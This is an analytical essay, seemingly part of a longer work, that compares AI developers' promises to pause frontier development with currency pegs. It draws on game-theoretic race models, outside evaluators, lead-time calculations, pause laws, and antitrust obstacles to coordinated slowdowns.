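1. A promiser keeps its word only while breaking it would cost more than keeping it.
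2. The cost of keeping a pause rises with competition.
3. The exit cost does not rise with competition.
4. So a pause promise fails when it matters most.

### How well the argument holds up

The record of pegs supports the first premise. Sweden and Britain could have borrowed more reserves, but gave up their pegs when defending them did more harm than their governments would accept. But the premise is hard to refute, because anyone can explain a kept promise afterwards by saying that breaking it would have done more harm. Testing it requires separate evidence about the harm, such as Sweden's rising unemployment.

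The exchange-rate evidence needs adjusting for AI developers, because a developer may want the safety that a pause brings even if it has promised nothing. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026 although no published threshold required it to. The net disadvantage of keeping a pause is therefore the ground a developer loses to rivals minus whatever danger it thinks the pause avoids.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a formal model for the second premise. Several developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all, and a developer that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize. With two developers, each accepts another month's delay only if it lowers cumulative risk (the monthly risks added together) by at least 5.0 percentage points. This threshold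 rises to 8.3 points with three developers and 10.6 with four, because with more rivals each developer has more potential winnings to take from others and counts a smaller share of the danger.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. They are based partly on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The result also assumes that the total danger stays the same as more developers join and is split among them. If each developer adds its own danger instead, developers may slow down as their number grows. The premise still seems right for the main case, a developer with close rivals, and Anthropic's explanation of its February decision is consistent with it.

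The third premise may be too favorable to pause promises, because competition also gives a developer an excuse to break one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the change. Their own first reaction was negative, but they later largely accepted the company's reasons, above all that one developer cannot solve the problem alone. If other observers judge the same way, a breach does less damage to a developer's reputation when competition is strong. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own commitments. Similarly, countries are more likely to leave a peg when others have recently done so.

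Amodei hopes instead for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. If customers chose the safest developer, a company that broke a safety promise would lose more customers when competition was stronger, and the third premise would be false. Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that this effect was too weak in February 2026 to protect the promise.

The three premises, if true, imply that a pause promise fails when competition is strongest. Concluding that it fails when it matters most also requires competition to peak when AI is most dangerous. The two may well coincide, because a model that can do more harm can usually also earn more money. But danger also threatens the developer, which gives it a reason to stop. OpenAI paused in August 2026 while preparing the first model it rated Critical. A more defensible conclusion is that a pause promise fails when competitive pressure exceeds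 the combined weight of the exit cost and the developer's own fear of disaster.

### Rivals' beliefs in the crisis model

In the simplified crisis model, a government breaks its peg when (p + e)²/2 exceeds the exit cost C. The same formula can describe a pause if we redefine its terms. Pressure, p, becomes the ground a developer loses to rivals who fully trust it to keep pausing. Expected devaluation, e, becomes the expected breach, which is how far rivals think the developer will go back to building without its promised safeguards. This is an analogy, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

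Doubt about a peg always makes the peg harder to keep, but doubt about a pause could make the pause either harder or easier to keep, depending on how rivals behave.

Suppose first that rivals slow down when they trust the pause, because they also fear a catastrophe and no longer need to hurry. If they doubt it, they speed up to avoid being behind when the developer resumes. Their doubt puts the developer further behind and so makes the pause harder to keep, as doubt does with a peg. With an exit cost of 1.5, a pause under pressure between 0.87 and 1.73 survives if rivals trust it and fails if they don't.

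Suppose instead that rivals speed up when they trust the pause, to win customers while the developer is paused. If they expect the developer to resume soon, they have less to gain from rushing, so doubt reduces the pressure to p − e. At a pressure of 2, a developer whose rivals trust it loses 4 by keeping the pause and 3.5 by breaking it, so it breaks the pause. If rivals expect a breach, the developer loses 1.78 by keeping the pause and 2.39 by breaking it, so it keeps the pause. Either belief therefore turns out to be wrong, and rivals' expectations can be correct only if they are uncertain, putting the chance of a breach at about 31% at this pressure.

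| What rivals do when they trust the pause | Pause holds below | Pause breaks above | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.87 | 1.73 | Holds if trusted, breaks if doubted |
| Carry on as before | 1.73 | 1.73 | No gap |
| Speed up | 1.73 | 2.60 | Neither trust nor doubt proves right |

The higher thresholds in the last row do not make such a pause safer, because rivals who exploit it also make p larger.

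The right policy depends on how rivals respond when they trust a pause to last. A government with a weak peg tries to make its promise more believable, and doing the same would help a developer whose rivals respond to trust by slowing down. But if trust makes rivals speed up, each step that convinces them the pause will last also increases the disadvantage of pausing. The comparison with self-fulfilling currency crises then fails, because doubt no longer brings about the breach that people fear.

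### What models of AI races predict

Early work on AI races mostly described how developers lead one another to cut safety work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which companies cut safety work until winning is barely worthwhile. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a firm that cuts safety to get ahead encourages its competitors to do the same. If haste spreads this way, restraint might too, but neither argument shows how rivals would respond to a pause.

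In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one developer slows down depends on the size of the prize. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But with three or more developers, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to 50%, where a small head start makes the most difference, giving it a reason to speed up.

Suppose one of three developers slows down, which raises each rival's chance of winning from 33% to 40%. If the prize is worth ten times as much as the rest of the company, Gan's formula implies that the gain in a rival's expected payoff from another month's head start falls from 3.8% to 3.6%, so the rival slows down too. If the prize is worth only as much as the rest of the company, the gain rises from 1.25% to 1.29%, so the rival speeds up.

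For small changes among equal developers, a rival responds to a pause by slowing down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of the company, where N is the number of developers. Below that threshold, the rival exploits the pause. The threshold is zero with two developers, so a rival always slows down. It rises to 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five, so rivals are more likely to exploit a pause when there are more developers.

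Gan's main example with three developers is exactly on the line, so a small slowdown by one of them has no effect on the others. But if one developer cuts capability research to almost nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change their pace of AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the best model gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the firms can sustain a safe pace, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are possible, which resembles the zone of multiple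 equilibria in currency-crisis models.

One of their numerical examples falls in this middle range. Two firms that start level and keep to a safe pace each earn about 16% more than if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. A firm's choice therefore depends on whether it expects its rival to show the same restraint, whereas with a peg the damage comes from speculators' doubts.

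Even in the cooperative outcome, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up, and both firms keep to the safe pace only after that. So even when the firms trust each other, a leader that pauses gives up its whole lead before the follower slows down in return.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other does. When firms cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

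*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do not draw on research into currency crises, so connecting them to pegs is an inference. Together they suggest that self-fulfilling doubt is a reasonable description of two evenly matched leaders who both fear disaster, but a poor one of a crowded field or a leader with followers eager to overtake it. The AI industry in 2026 has features of both situations. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay came within a few months of one another, which is consistent with mutual restraint, but they were too short and too few to show how rivals would respond to a long pause.

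### Other ways a pause differs from a peg

Traders test a peg every day, so its survival is evidence about how firm the government is. A pause promise isn't tested until a model meets its trigger. In the earlier example of firm and weak governments, the chance that a government is firm rises from 50% to 70% once its peg survives the first year. If developers were split the same way, a year in which nothing triggered a pause promise would leave the chance that a developer is firm at 50%. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months without requiring a pause, so its age was no evidence of its strength. The finding that old pegs are safer than new ones therefore doesn't carry over to untested promises.

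Anyone can see when a currency falls below its promised rate, and the gold standard's exception for wars worked partly because a government could hardly pretend to be at war. But an AI developer often decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A developer under pressure can thus avoid a pause without visibly breaking its promise.

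Doubts about a peg also show up in interest rates, but pause promises have no equivalent market price. Share prices give only a faint signal of whether investors expect a pause. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that AI stocks fell in the week after industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. But a 2% fall, for example, could mean a 10% chance of a pause that costs a company a fifth of its value, or a 40% chance of one that costs it a twentieth. It could also reflect unrelated worries about AI. The fall does suggest that investors expect slowing down to be expensive, which Martin sees as a strong incentive against restraint for companies preparing to sell shares.

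Nobody gains as directly from the end of a pause as speculators do from the end of a peg. Rivals that exploit a pause gain while it lasts, much as hedge funds in 1998 could profit from falling Hong Kong shares even if the peg held. A sudden attack on a pause is therefore unlikely. The pause would more probably weaken over months as rivals' products improved, which is closer to Krugman's steadily worsening economy than to a run.

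Pegs and pauses differ most in what happens when the promise is broken. Britain was probably better off outside the Exchange Rate Mechanism, and it received most of the benefit of leaving. If a developer abandons a pause that was needed, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision. In Gan's three-developer model, each developer counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and the model excludes losses to everyone else. The evidence that governments often leave pegs too late is therefore a poor reason for developers to leave pauses early, though Dearnaley's argument about less careful rivals still applies.

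### A lead as reserves

A developer that is ahead can pause until its rivals catch up, much as a central bank can defend a peg until its reserves run out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long catching up might take for two countries. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as the gap closes and it has less to learn from them.

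A lead also loses value during a pause that both sides observe. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. In the example, the two countries can sustain an agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it for about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, they cannot sustain one at all. Gan assumed the benefits and costs used to calculate how long an agreement can last. Competing companies may have less time than countries, since their leads are usually shorter.

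Nobody can be sure in advance that a developer's lead is long enough for it to keep a promise to pause until its models are safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe but allows no more than 12 months' delay, so that a rival cannot take the lead. No policy can meet both conditions if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

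Reserves allow a government to keep its peg but do not make it willing to. Argentina had ample reserves less than a year before its peg collapsed. Similarly, a lead over rivals allows an AI developer to keep a pause promise but does not make it willing to. Unlike reserves, which a central bank can borrow, a developer's lead can be extended during a pause only if its rivals slow down.

### Law as the automatic rule

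Under an orthodox currency board, the monetary base shrinks when reserves leave, whatever officials think. The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that stopped every developer's training when a model met a stated condition. Such a law would also remove much of rivals' reason to exploit a pause, since they would have to stop too. In Gan's three-developer model, most of the benefit comes from binding all three.

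Such a law needs a condition that people can observe. Gan lists what a regulator would have to check under several possible rules. To enforce a pause, it would have to confirm that nobody was using computing power to train or improve models, whereas a cap on risk would require it to rely on outside assessors to estimate the risk. A rule about computing power could therefore be nearly automatic, but it fixes the pace of development and leaves the danger uncertain. A peg involves a similar compromise, because an exchange rate is easier to check than inflation but may not suit the economy.

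Argentina's convertibility law is the main warning, because it delayed the exit from the peg but didn't prevent it. A pause law would need to state how the pause can be changed or ended. Otherwise, officials might keep a harmful rule too long and then drop it all at once. Hong Kong's experience suggests that even a rule that looks automatic relies on officials' judgement in a crisis.

### Evaluators and secret progress

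Outside evaluators working inside a company could tell rivals whether it is really pausing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, one can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. If safety research advances at half of full speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a three-month lead. Longer delays make a safe pace harder to sustain, except when the risk is so high that firms would keep to it anyway. Evaluators who reported internal progress promptly would shorten the delay.

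They would not have to catch every breach. In Gan's example of two countries, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it, because the other side would respond by restarting its own programme. But that chance is a poor guarantee of safety, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

Altman has said that OpenAI will follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei cites the supervisors inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that they are there because governments require them. An AI company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it likes. Karpf also expects poorly paid evaluators to seek jobs at the companies they watch, and well-paid ones to depend on those companies' money.

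Karpf is right that voluntary access is weak protection, though a company that expelled its evaluators during a pause would at least alert everyone else. Evaluators may also excuse the breaches they find, as the IMF did when it kept granting Argentina waivers. They therefore need to say beforehand what they will treat as a breach and how they will respond.

### Joint pacing as mutual support

If developers slowed down together, each would fall less far behind its competitors by pausing, just as support from other central banks can make a peg easier to defend. But such support may end when it starts to hurt the supporter, as the Bundesbank's limited help for sterling shows. A joint slowdown is also weakened by competition for the same customers, because a developer that leaves the agreement gains an advantage over those that stay.

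Gan concludes that a voluntary agreement on pace would not hold. In the example with three developers, they would jointly benefit from another month's delay if it lowered cumulative risk by 0.25 percentage points, but a developer deciding for itself would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, largely because their firms can threaten to start racing again if the other one does, whereas Gan's developers choose a research share once and cannot respond to a breach. Real developers can respond, so voluntary pacing is probably possible if the danger is high enough and developers notice breaches quickly. It would be easier for a small group than a large one.

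The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not such an agreement. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. More safety work could even lead developers to move faster. In Gan's model, if every developer raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, each also raises its capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but with the same safety work and a common limit on research, it would fall to 4%.

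Competition law is another obstacle. Within days of the September calls for a slowdown, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the four consumers who sued based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. A US waiver might not be enough, because Europe has no authority the companies could ask for one, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

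Unlike central banks in the Exchange Rate Mechanism, AI developers have no formal duty to support one another. The statements they would need to make to coordinate a pause could also be used as evidence against them in court.
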